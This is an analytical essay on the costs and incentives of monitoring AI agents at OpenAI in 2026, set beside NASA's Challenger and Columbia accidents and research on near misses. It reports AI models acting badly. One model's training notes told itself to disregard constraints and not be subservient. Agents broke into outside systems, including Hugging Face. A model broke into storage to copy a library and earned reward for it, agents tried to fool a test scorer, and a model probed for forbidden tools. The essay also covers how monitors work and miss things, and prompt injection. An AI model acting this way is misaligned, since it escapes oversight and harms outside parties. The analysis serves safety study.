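OpenAI already puts considerable effort into checking its products, using AI models to look for misbehavior across millions of conversations. It has found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. Since OpenAI can find problems through shifts in a user's tone, it had the skill to monitor its own evaluations.

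OpenAI has also caught some problems in training. One of the first six incidents on its public list came from a training run for a version of its Astra model, which left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints and feel "no obligation to be subservient". Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI counted 27 such cases. Nothing in that account suggests that the notes affected anyone outside OpenAI, so the company could probably have kept them private.

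The company has also been frank about at least some larger failures. On July 20, the day before it published its first account of the Hugging Face attack, it described how another internal model had misbehaved during long tasks. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, by a specialist in testing chips and self-driving cars, calls both reports "unusually candid".

OpenAI's long list of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how it compares with its rivals. Two developers might each have agents that break into ten outside systems in a year. One searches its logs, finds eight of the break-ins and publishes them, while the other never looks and learns of one when a victim complains. Anyone counting public incidents would conclude that the first developer was eight times as dangerous, although it had the better checks.

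OpenAI's list is also incomplete. Its disclosure framework is voluntary, so the company can still withhold cases, and it adopted the framework only after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode. OpenAI describes its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It also notes that the industry has no shared standard for reporting misalignment, so each developer can decide what counts as an incident.

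## What a check costs, and who gains from running it

The checks that AI developers skipped would have cost more than they appear to after an incident. A developer doesn't know in advance which run will go wrong, so to catch one bad run it has to pay for monitoring thousands of harmless ones. It also needs people to answer the alerts, and others might have borne much of the loss it prevents.

### What the 20% is a percentage of

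OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring requires additional computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce text or actions. In reinforcement learning, the 20% applies to the model's attempts at its tasks, which are inference, but not to the training updates that follow, which adjust the model itself.

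The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On August 7, when OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have a critical level of hacking ability, it extended the monitoring to all other uses of Astra with tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing the monitoring takes up. If monitored inference is half of OpenAI's computing, the 20% overhead is 10% of the total. If it is a tenth, the overhead is 2%.

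If the monitored inference costs $1 billion a year, the monitor costs $200 million, a hundred times as much as the $2 million monitor in the first section's worked example. The smaller monitor prevented $10 million in expected losses, so the risk would have to be 20 times greater to justify the larger cost. Monitoring on this scale is hard to call cheap, though it may still be worthwhile for a company whose models can break into other companies.

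Monitoring ExploitGym alone would have been cheap. If one run of the test cost $1 million in inference, a 20% overhead would have added $200,000. Nobody knew beforehand that this test would go wrong, but it asked agents to hack with the usual filters off, so it belonged near the top of any list of runs to watch. OpenAI had given priority to work that combined advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. That was reasonable, but it left out this test, in which agents had the abilities and the tools and needed only a way through the network.

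The new system works in stages, which helps limit the cost. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. The total cost depends heavily on how often that happens. If the detectors add 1% to a session's computing and a full investigation takes as much computing as the session itself, the overhead is 6% when the detectors pass on 5% of sessions and 20% when they pass on 19%. OpenAI could save money by making the detectors less sensitive, but it would miss more.

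### A monitor that raised seven alerts a day

In March 2026 OpenAI described a narrower program for the coding agents its own staff use. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* explains that GPT-5.4 Thinking, another OpenAI model, read the full record of each session at its maximum reasoning effort. It reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking bad behavior to test the system, and none triggered an alert at the highest level.

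That is about seven alerts a day, which one person could have handled in little more than an hour at ten minutes each. The monitor also flagged every problem that employees had reported on their own, plus others they would probably have missed. OpenAI could not say how many problems the monitor had missed. Still, four months before the Hugging Face attack, the company had a working monitor that took little staff time.

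The monitor reviewed sessions only after they had finished. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI hoped to shorten the delay and eventually check actions before agents carry them out. Checking actions first would prevent more harm, but every agent would have to wait for the monitor's approval, which would slow its work in addition to requiring extra computing.

### Nine real alerts among ten thousand

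A monitor that is rarely wrong can still produce mostly false alarms if dangerous sessions are rare enough. Suppose a developer runs 10 million sessions a month and 10 of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. In general, the share of alerts that are true is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

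where b is the share of sessions that are dangerous, d the chance that the monitor catches a dangerous one, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. Here the answer is about 0.09%, or one alert in 1,100.

At ten minutes each, these alerts take almost 1,700 hours a month to review, about the work of ten full-time staff. If each reviewer costs the company $300,000 a year, all ten cost $3 million, more than the $2 million monitor in the worked example. Each reviewer would see a real alert about once every 23 working days.

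Making the monitor catch every dangerous session would add only one true alert a month. Reducing the false-alarm rate, f, would help much more. In OpenAI's March program, the monitor raised 1,000 moderate alerts from at least 20 million sessions, so it flagged no more than 0.005% of them. At that rate, the 10 million sessions in the example would produce about 500 false alarms a month, which would take half of one person's time to review.

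But the March program partly avoided false alarms by setting a high bar for an alert. AiNews lists three kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI called common, meaning that each occurred in less than 1% of traffic. One was working around restrictions. Even a rate of 0.1% across 20 million sessions would mean 20,000 cases, so most evidently didn't trigger a moderate alert. When agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, the same monitor might have classified this as another harmless workaround.

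The false-alarm rate would probably also be higher on a hacking test, where ordinary work looks like an attack. If a monitor had wrongly flagged 5% of 30,000 ExploitGym agents in a week, it would have produced 1,500 false alarms. Reviewing them would have taken about six people, which OpenAI could have afforded.

A second monitor can further reduce the number of alerts people have to review. If it dismisses 99% of the false alerts in the original example and keeps 90% of the true ones, about 100 false alerts and 8 true ones remain. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. Two language models with similar training may well misread the same sessions.

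False alarms also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues. A flagged task that another company's software started through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops. If 1% of 10,000 monthly false alarms stopped a task, customers would lose 100 legitimate tasks a month.

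### What needless alarms do to the people who answer them

Intensive care units have had this problem for years. Researchers at UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco recorded the alarms from 461 adult patients' monitors over 31 days. Healthcare Innovation's *UCSF Researchers Log 2.5M Patient Alarms in One Month* puts the total at 2,558,760, or about 82,500 a day across five units. Of the arrhythmia alarms the researchers examined, which signal an irregular heartbeat, 88.8% were false.

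Other estimates vary, partly because an alarm can be accurate and still call for no action. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% require action. An adult in intensive care sets off about 820 alarms a day, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*.

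Staff who hear this many needless alarms become less sensitive to all alarms, which researchers call alarm fatigue. They respond late or not at all, and some nurses switch alarms off when they shouldn't. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have both attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites an FDA count of 566 alarm-related deaths. The count doesn't separate deaths due to alarm fatigue from others, such as those in which the alarm never sounded.

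Even so, about one arrhythmia alarm in nine at UCSF was real, a much higher rate than one in 1,100. Someone reviewing AI sessions would have more reason than a nurse to assume that the next alert was false. Such fatigue would lower *a*, the chance that someone acts on an alert, so the monitor would stop fewer failures even if the software stayed the same.

Alarm fatigue is a poor explanation for what happened at OpenAI on June 27. The responders investigated the alert, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were overwhelmed by other alerts. A fear of false alarms could help explain why nobody had extended the monitor to a hacking test, but OpenAI has not given that as a reason.

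### Whose loss it is

The decision rule has so far compared the cost of a check with the whole loss that it might prevent. A company that looks only at its own accounts will count only the part it would have to pay. If s is that share, the company runs the check when

c < s × p × q × L

If the company in the worked example bears 10% of the loss, its own benefit from the $2 million monitor falls from $10 million to $1 million, so it saves money by skipping the check. Everyone else loses $9 million. The company gains from the check only if its share of the loss, s, is above 20%, and the cost of hiring people to review alerts would raise that threshold.

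After the July attack, Hugging Face had to shut out the intruders and investigate thousands of recorded events, while OpenAI paid for its own repairs and delays. The share of the total cost that fell on OpenAI, s, is unknown. This share probably falls as accidents get worse. A company with $50 billion in assets can't pay for more than a tenth of a $500 billion disaster, even if a court orders it to pay for everything.

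Monitoring can also bring benefits that go entirely to the developer. OpenAI found that one of its models, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, had broken into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Training rewarded the model for this, which taught it to cheat. A monitor that caught the cheating would have made the model both better and safer. It would also have warned OpenAI that agents taking ExploitGym were trying to fool the scorer.

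If v is the yearly value of such benefits, the company should run the check when c < v + s × p × q × L. In the example with s at 10%, a v of $1.5 million is enough to make the $2 million monitor worthwhile again. This makes OpenAI's gap in monitoring harder to explain by self-interest alone, because the company as a whole would have gained something from monitoring its tests even if it cared little about Hugging Face.

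### Why prevention earns so little credit

Inside a company, the people who do the work for a safety check are often not the people who benefit from it. A researcher who spends a week connecting a test to a monitor delivers results a week late. If the monitor prevents an accident, the company benefits, but nobody can identify the accident it prevented.

The management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman modeled this problem in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), drawing on their studies of manufacturing companies. In their model, a group divides its time between doing its work and improving how it works, which includes maintenance and fixing the causes of defects. Output depends on the hours spent working and on the group's capability. If people don't maintain that capability, it declines, but slowly.

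People under pressure to produce more spend less time on improvement. Output rises at once because they have more time for production, but the damage to capability shows up later. Managers see the quick rise and conclude that pressure works. When output eventually falls, they apply more pressure, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap.

An example with invented numbers shows why the harm from dropping prevention is hard to notice. A team works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them on prevention. It produces 32 units a week, and its capability stays constant. Then it stops doing prevention. It produces 40 units in the first week, but its capability now falls by 3% a week. Its weekly output stays above 32 units for eight weeks and drops below that from the ninth. Its total output doesn't fall behind what it would have produced with prevention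 until the seventeenth week. A manager who reviews the change after eight weeks will find that it raised output every week.

Getting out of the trap is unpleasant too. If the team returns to prevention in the ninth week, its output drops from about 31 units to 25, because it has fewer hours for work and hasn't yet regained its capability. The manager who restores prevention looks responsible for the drop.

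Repenning and Sterman add that companies tend to reward people who rescue a failing project more than people who keep theirs from failing. OpenAI's July 5 response was such a rescue. Responders opened the incident at 19:50 UTC and, according to OpenAI, had a rebuilt Artifactory online about five and a half hours later. Everyone whose jobs depended on the server would have noticed the fast repair. Investigating why agents kept leaving each other notes would have taken longer, kept the tests offline, and produced less visible results. OpenAI hasn't said how it rewarded anyone, so the response is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it.

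OpenAI also experienced something like the slow loss of capability in a poorly maintained factory. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for forbidden tools and access as training went on, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. Each week without a monitor on that behavior may have made the next week's agents a little more dangerous. The comparison with a factory is limited, though, because unmaintained machines break down often enough for managers to learn from it, while an AI developer might go for years without a serious accident.

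The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related result in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) for employees with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. A school that pays teachers by their students' test scores, for instance, may get better scores and less of the curiosity and creative thinking that the tests don't capture. This can happen even if the teachers are neither lazy nor greedy, because they have limited time and the school pays for only one of the ways they could spend it.

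Holmström and Milgrom worked out how strong the reward for measured work should be. In the simplest version, where the measurement is exact, the best bonus for one more unit of measured work is

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of that unit, B₂ the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and k the amount of unmeasured work that the extra unit pushes out. Suppose a unit of finished testing is worth $1,000, a unit of work on monitoring is worth $1,500, and each extra unit of testing displaces half a unit of monitoring. The best bonus is $250, much less than the $1,000 that testing seems to deserve. If each unit of testing displaces two-thirds of a unit of monitoring, the best bonus is zero. When the measurement is noisy and the employee dislikes risk, any positive bonus should be smaller still.

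The problem is worse when the company bears only a share s of the losses. If s is one tenth and all the value of monitoring comes from avoiding losses, the company will value a unit of monitoring at $150 instead of $1,500. Its best bonus for finishing tests quickly then rises from $250 to $925. Paying that bonus is in the company's own interest.

AI developers can easily count benchmark scores, releases and revenue, but not the accidents they avoided. Whether they tie pay closely to those counts is mostly private, so the result is more a reason to ask about bonuses than evidence about any one company. Holmström and Milgrom proposed dividing the tasks, so that people whose work is hard to measure don't also have work that earns a bonus. A separate monitoring team could then work slowly without losing a bonus.

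### Racing other developers

Competition adds to the pressure to skip monitoring. With a fixed supply of computers, a developer that accepts a 20% overhead on all its inference needs 12 months to do what an unmonitored rival does in 10. If both monitor, neither gains an advantage. Each may prefer that to neither monitoring, but still be tempted to skip its own monitoring, because that would put it ahead of a rival that monitors and keep it level with one that doesn't.

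A shared rule would remove much of that temptation. According to AiNews, OpenAI believes that monitoring like its own should become standard for internal coding agents across the industry. OpenAI may want this for safety, but it would also benefit commercially if its rivals had to bear the same cost. For now it is bearing the cost itself. Constantin reports that OpenAI told customers it would not bill them for the new monitoring, even though its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "significant compute cost" from extending it to customers' use of tools.

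The race could also affect how easy models are to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing for inference, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to choose the larger one.

In early September 2026, reports circulated that OpenAI might have limited how much of Astra's output people could see in order to make the model more capable. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (The Next Web, 2026). He evidently thought that rivals might copy such a shortcut if they believed OpenAI had taken it. The pressure to take such shortcuts remained even though people on both sides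 of the exchange had signed the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to protect this kind of monitoring.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a stronger line in August. He told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted by TheZvi, that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum" and that it was a good time to slow down. OpenAI had already given up some momentum by pausing some of its training, which makes the remarks more credible, but they are weaker evidence of how the company weighed momentum against safety before July. Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, which shows the risk of pausing alone.

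### When the incident costs more than the check

A company that cares only about beating its competitors still has a reason to run checks, because an accident can halt its work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its strengthened security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. Some smaller experiments were still waiting on September 1, according to OpenAI.

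This is a good argument for checks that use little computing, but a weaker one for monitoring everything. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing a company's work needs, ten weeks of it uses as much computing as the company would lose if its computers sat idle during a two-week pause. Over a full year, monitoring would use more than ten weeks' worth. A company that expected one two-week pause a year, and counted no other losses, would save computing by skipping the monitoring and accepting the pause.

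This estimate is incomplete. The largest run may have stopped for longer than two weeks, engineers had to secure one workload after another, and a lost month matters more to a company with close rivals than the price of the computing. But OpenAI probably found other uses for some of the idle machines. It also slowed down partly because of Astra's hacking ability, so a monitor that prevented the Hugging Face attack might not have prevented the whole delay.

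If the ExploitGym test used 1% as much computing as the work OpenAI later paused, monitoring that test alone for a week at a 20% overhead would have used about a thousandth of the computing that a two-week pause left idle. But if each research team has a fixed allowance of computing, the team running ExploitGym would have had to give up some of its own for the monitor, while the pause mostly held up other teams.

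## How repeated success makes warnings look normal

A company can look up the price of a monitor, but it has to guess at the risk of going without one, and people tend to base that guess on what has happened so far, which is usually nothing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept repeated departures from expected performance. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart just over a minute after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

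### How NASA came to accept burned O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a segmented steel tube of solid fuel. At each joint, a rubber ring called the primary O-ring kept the burning gas in, and a second ring served as a backup. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

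Vaughan found the same cycle repeating for years. Something unexpected happened to an O-ring, NASA officially acknowledged the danger, engineers analyzed it, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and returned safely. At the next review, engineers compared new damage with the amount they had already accepted rather than with the original expectation of no damage.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring that was a little over a quarter of an inch thick. NASA left this out of its top-level review before the next flight. For the next two years, the rings came back with little or no damage. Then, in February 1984, gas burned rings in two joints on a single flight. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring had still held with 0.095 inches missing, which left a safety margin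 of under 6%. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, recorded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches".

In January 1985 the shuttle made its coldest launch yet, with its booster joints at 53°F, and hot gas got past primary O-rings in both boosters. Thiokol told NASA that this could happen again on the next flight, and called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable".

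In June, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found erosion beyond the calculated maximum. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The backup had held, but it was burned too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which meant that each flight needed a justification before it could launch. He then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. When a member of the Commission later asked him whether NASA had raised its limits as the damage grew, even when the primary ring had failed to seal, Mulloy agreed that it had.

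Mulloy had an explanation for the April damage. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air. At low pressure, the putty that shielded the rings from heat could hide a ring that wasn't sealed, so NASA raised the pressure. This gave engineers more confidence in the seals, but the air also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through the holes, making the rings more likely to burn. When NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage to those rings rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds, it reached 88%.

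### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was far colder than for any earlier flight. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but the company's managers reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections, and the shuttle lifted off with its joints at about 31°F. According to the Rogers Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continued opposition.

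According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that it wasn't safe to fly. A contractor normally has to show that its rocket is safe, but after so many reviews had accepted burned O-rings, the people who wanted to delay the launch had to show that this flight would be different.

They could have made a stronger case with records they already had. That night, managers compared the temperatures of the flights on which heat had damaged the rings. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The comparison left out the flights without damage, which someone could have added to the chart in a few minutes. When the Rogers Commission included them, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance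 of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the Commission could see the results before choosing where to divide the flights.

Thiokol had also done a simple bench test in 1985, squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart, as the joint did at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. A ring in a real booster had less than a second to seal. Thiokol sent Marshall these results in August, more than five months before the launch.

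### Rule followers or reckless managers

In the popular account of the Challenger disaster, managers knew the danger and risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Another early explanation was groupthink, in which a close-knit group suppresses its doubts. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, groupthink was the dominant theory until Vaughan's book came out.

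Vaughan expected to find wrongdoing but changed her mind. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and the success of later flights had convinced engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. They mostly followed NASA's procedures, which made them more confident that they had done everything they could.

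In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings were hard to interpret at the time. A damaged ring was often followed by a flight with less damage or none, so a fix seemed to have worked. Some damage occurred in such unusual circumstances, like the cold in January 1985, that engineers didn't expect it to recur. Later, damage became so frequent that it looked normal. Many other parts also had problems on every mission, so engineers had to divide their attention between those and the burned rings.

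Schedule pressure still played a part. NASA stopped flights to fix problems that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, which suggests that its managers cared about safety. But it would not delay the schedule for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be withstanding.

Other historians put more weight on managers. NASA's *The Challenger Accident*, from a history of the Marshall center, recounts the Commission's finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, but failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. According to NASA (2006), the historian Brown attributes both shuttle accidents to a gap between the managers who ran the program and the engineers who maintained and analyzed the shuttle.

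The Commission's record supports these critics on some points. Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's book credits her with finding that "no rules were broken", but NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and officials at that level apparently never heard of this one. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the system listed the problem as closed, an entry Mulloy called a mistake.

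By then, some engineers no longer regarded the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his company that a failed joint could kill people. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team working on the rings was "constantly being delayed by every possible means".

I think Vaughan's explanation works best for the years up to the spring of 1985, when most of the people involved seem to have believed their own analysis. In his July memo, Boisjoly described the earlier approach as a "mistakenly accepted position". The critics are more convincing about the last six months, because by then the engineers closest to the problem had changed their minds and needed time and staff that only managers could give them.

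### The foam that hit Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle to a problem it had long known about. Foam insulation kept breaking off the shuttle's external fuel tank, in pieces ranging from the size of popcorn to that of a briefcase. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) explains that engineers at first considered this dangerous, because parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so delicate that a lightly pressed thumbnail left a mark. But the shuttles kept returning safely. The board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam from one spot, the left bipod ramp, had come off on about 10% of the flights for which investigators had visible evidence.

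On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing a little over a minute after launch. Nobody noticed until staff reviewed the launch photographs the next day, according to a NASA case study (2011). The obvious check was to have a military or intelligence agency photograph the wing in orbit. NASA engineers or managers made three separate requests for images, none of which produced a picture. The accident investigation board also counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, in an account reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth on February 1, and the shuttle broke apart with seven people aboard.

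Hal Gehman, chairman of the board that investigated the Columbia accident, testified that NASA's bureaucracy had prevented it from accepting an offer of images, Furniss reported in Flight International. Gehman added that nobody knew whether the images would have changed the outcome, but they would at least have replaced an assumption with evidence. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a piece of foam and doubted that it was the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

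The board concluded that NASA had normalized foam damage much as it had normalized burned O-rings. Vaughan worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer, so its conclusion is less independent support for her theory than it appears to be. Her role doesn't change the facts that foam had hit the shuttle on flight after flight and that engineers asked for the pictures.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

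Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, and NASA's leaders took this as support for treating it as an operational vehicle. If each flight independently has the same chance p of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24.

| Chance of losing the shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79% |
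| 2% | 62% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 11.7% | 5% |

The last row is the usual 95% upper bound. It comes from setting the chance of the streak to 5% and solving for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The shuttle's record was compatible with losing almost one shuttle in every eight or nine flights. After n flights without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is about 3/n, so NASA would have needed about 300 such flights to bring the bound below 1%.

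A safe record still justifies some confidence. Suppose an engineer thinks a design is equally likely to be sound, failing on average once in 100 flights, or bad, failing once in 10. After 24 safe flights, the chance that the design is bad falls from 50% to 9%.

But this calculation ignores the burned rings. Suppose that a sound design would burn its rings on 10% of flights and a bad one on 50%. Seven of the 24 flights had the damage that the Commission counted. Including that evidence triples the estimated chance of a bad design, to 27%. An organization that records only whether the shuttle came back loses its most useful evidence about the design.

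The bound also holds only if the next flight is like the earlier ones. Challenger's joints were 22 degrees colder than on any of the 24 previous flights, so those flights were a poor guide to its safety.

### Why close calls feel like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people make this mistake when they judge someone else's decisions. Participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Ratings after a failure differed significantly from the others, but participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, an error that experience at NASA evidently didn't prevent.

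In a second set of experiments, people who had learned of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who had not. The near misses made the danger feel smaller, but participants did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were sensibly updating their estimates, as the engineer in the example above did, but this didn't seem to be the main reason for the riskier choices. If people take more risk because the danger feels smaller, showing managers the correct probability might not be enough to change what they do.

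A later study found a similar tendency in pilots. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes how 142 pilots read fictional accounts of colleagues without an instrument rating who had taken off into doubtful weather. The participants treated close calls much like flights that had gone safely.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risk after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, and less if they see it as one that almost happened. After the 1985 flights, for example, an engineer could have expressed the first view by writing "the backup ring held", or the second by writing "only the backup ring held". Organizations have some control over this wording. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages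 to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, found that short messages made people judge near misses more critically.

These experiments isolate the effect of past success, which is hard to see in an accident report, because the participants had no launch schedule to meet and no boss to please. But they only read about a case and gave an answer, while NASA's engineers had years to gather data and several layers of review to catch a mistake. The experiments make it more believable that success misled NASA, but they don't show how much of the error a good review would remove.

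### Drift without an official decision

Two other accounts describe organizations that move toward danger without formally accepting a new risk. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, describes work as limited by cost, effort and safety. If the work costs too much, the organization fails financially, and if it takes too much effort, the staff can't keep up. Managers therefore try to cut costs, and workers try to save effort. Both tend to move the work toward the limit of safe operation, which is often hard to see until someone crosses it.

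Rasmussen's account needs no burned rings or other warnings. Uber's decision to drop the second person from its test cars fits it fairly well.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. He called the slow movement of everyday practice away from written procedures "practical drift". Each group adapts the rules to its own work, and nothing goes wrong until it has to rely on another group that still expects everyone to follow the original rules. The helicopter crews and fighter pilots, for instance, were using different radio frequencies.

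An organization's paperwork can help distinguish these accounts. NASA raised the acceptable amount of O-ring damage in official documents, with supporting analysis, which best fits Vaughan's account. Foam shedding is a mixed case. The fuel tank's original requirements ruled it out, yet NASA kept flying while it happened, which looks more like Snook's gap between rule and practice. The two problems also need different remedies, because auditors who compare practice with the written standard would catch practical drift but miss a standard that had itself become too loose.

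### The drift that ends harmlessly

All three accounts draw heavily on disasters, so they can't show how often similar drift ends without one. If 90% of the organizations in an industry drift and drifting does no harm, about nine in ten of its disasters will happen at organizations that drifted. If only 10% drift in another industry, but drifting makes a disaster 81 times as likely, the share will be about the same. Someone who studies only the disasters can't tell these two industries apart.

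Vaughan's own description of the shuttle makes this a serious problem. If many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, NASA must have accepted many anomalies that never destroyed anything. She also points out that hindsight draws attention to whatever preceded an accident, while the mistakes an organization avoided are easy to miss. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, from a magazine for workplace health specialists, adds that until something bad happens, most people see near misses as false alarms, which some are.

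The Air Force's Titan III rocket had joints similar to Challenger's, and in March 1984 an engineer named George Morefield told Mulloy that the Titan's history was "quite similar". In test firings, gas had routinely broken through the Titan's putty at a single point and reached the O-ring. Yet Titans had flown more than a thousand of these joints without a failure, which by the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.3% per joint. Morefield still thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail and recommended a panel to look into the putty, though someone at NASA could reasonably have found the Titan's record reassuring.

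A better test would select anomalies without regard to what happened later. Researchers could list every anomaly that NASA had accepted by the end of 1984, note which ones had exceeded an earlier limit, and count how many in each group later caused serious damage. They could do the same at several organizations with similar equipment, including some that never had an accident. If the anomalies that had exceeded earlier limits caused serious damage no more often than the rest, a widening standard would be a poor warning sign.

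Design World describes a study of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which did not select missions because they had ended in disaster. People recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. This finding is useful to managers, but it doesn't show how often an unnoticed near miss leads to a loss.

### AI products and the warnings of 2026

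In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, arguing that companies were relying too heavily on the output of language models, especially in agents. Models don't follow instructions consistently, and an attacker can plant new instructions in a web page or document that a model reads (prompt injection). Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies reason that "it worked last time" and relax or drop human oversight. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who recommended the essay, had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm.

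Rehberger is right that a company can mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. An AI company can in principle put a tighter upper bound on its failure rate than NASA could, because a popular product runs far more often than a shuttle. A million sessions without a serious failure would put that bound at about 3 in a million. But this works only if the company would have noticed a failure, and OpenAI took months to find several of its agents' break-ins. It also assumes that the risk stays the same. Attackers can wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing, so a million sessions without an attack are little evidence of what would happen during one.

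The label "normalization of deviance" fits less well, because Vaughan's engineers tested the rings, calculated how much damage they could survive and defended their conclusions in formal reviews. Rehberger describes companies that let oversight lapse without doing any of this, which is closer to what Rasmussen and Snook had in mind. Willison's summary of deviance as "ignoring safety protocols" is also close to the popular reading that Vaughan rejected. Rehberger's essay is better read as a hypothesis about where AI products are heading, since it identifies a pattern across an industry without tracing a series of decisions inside one company.

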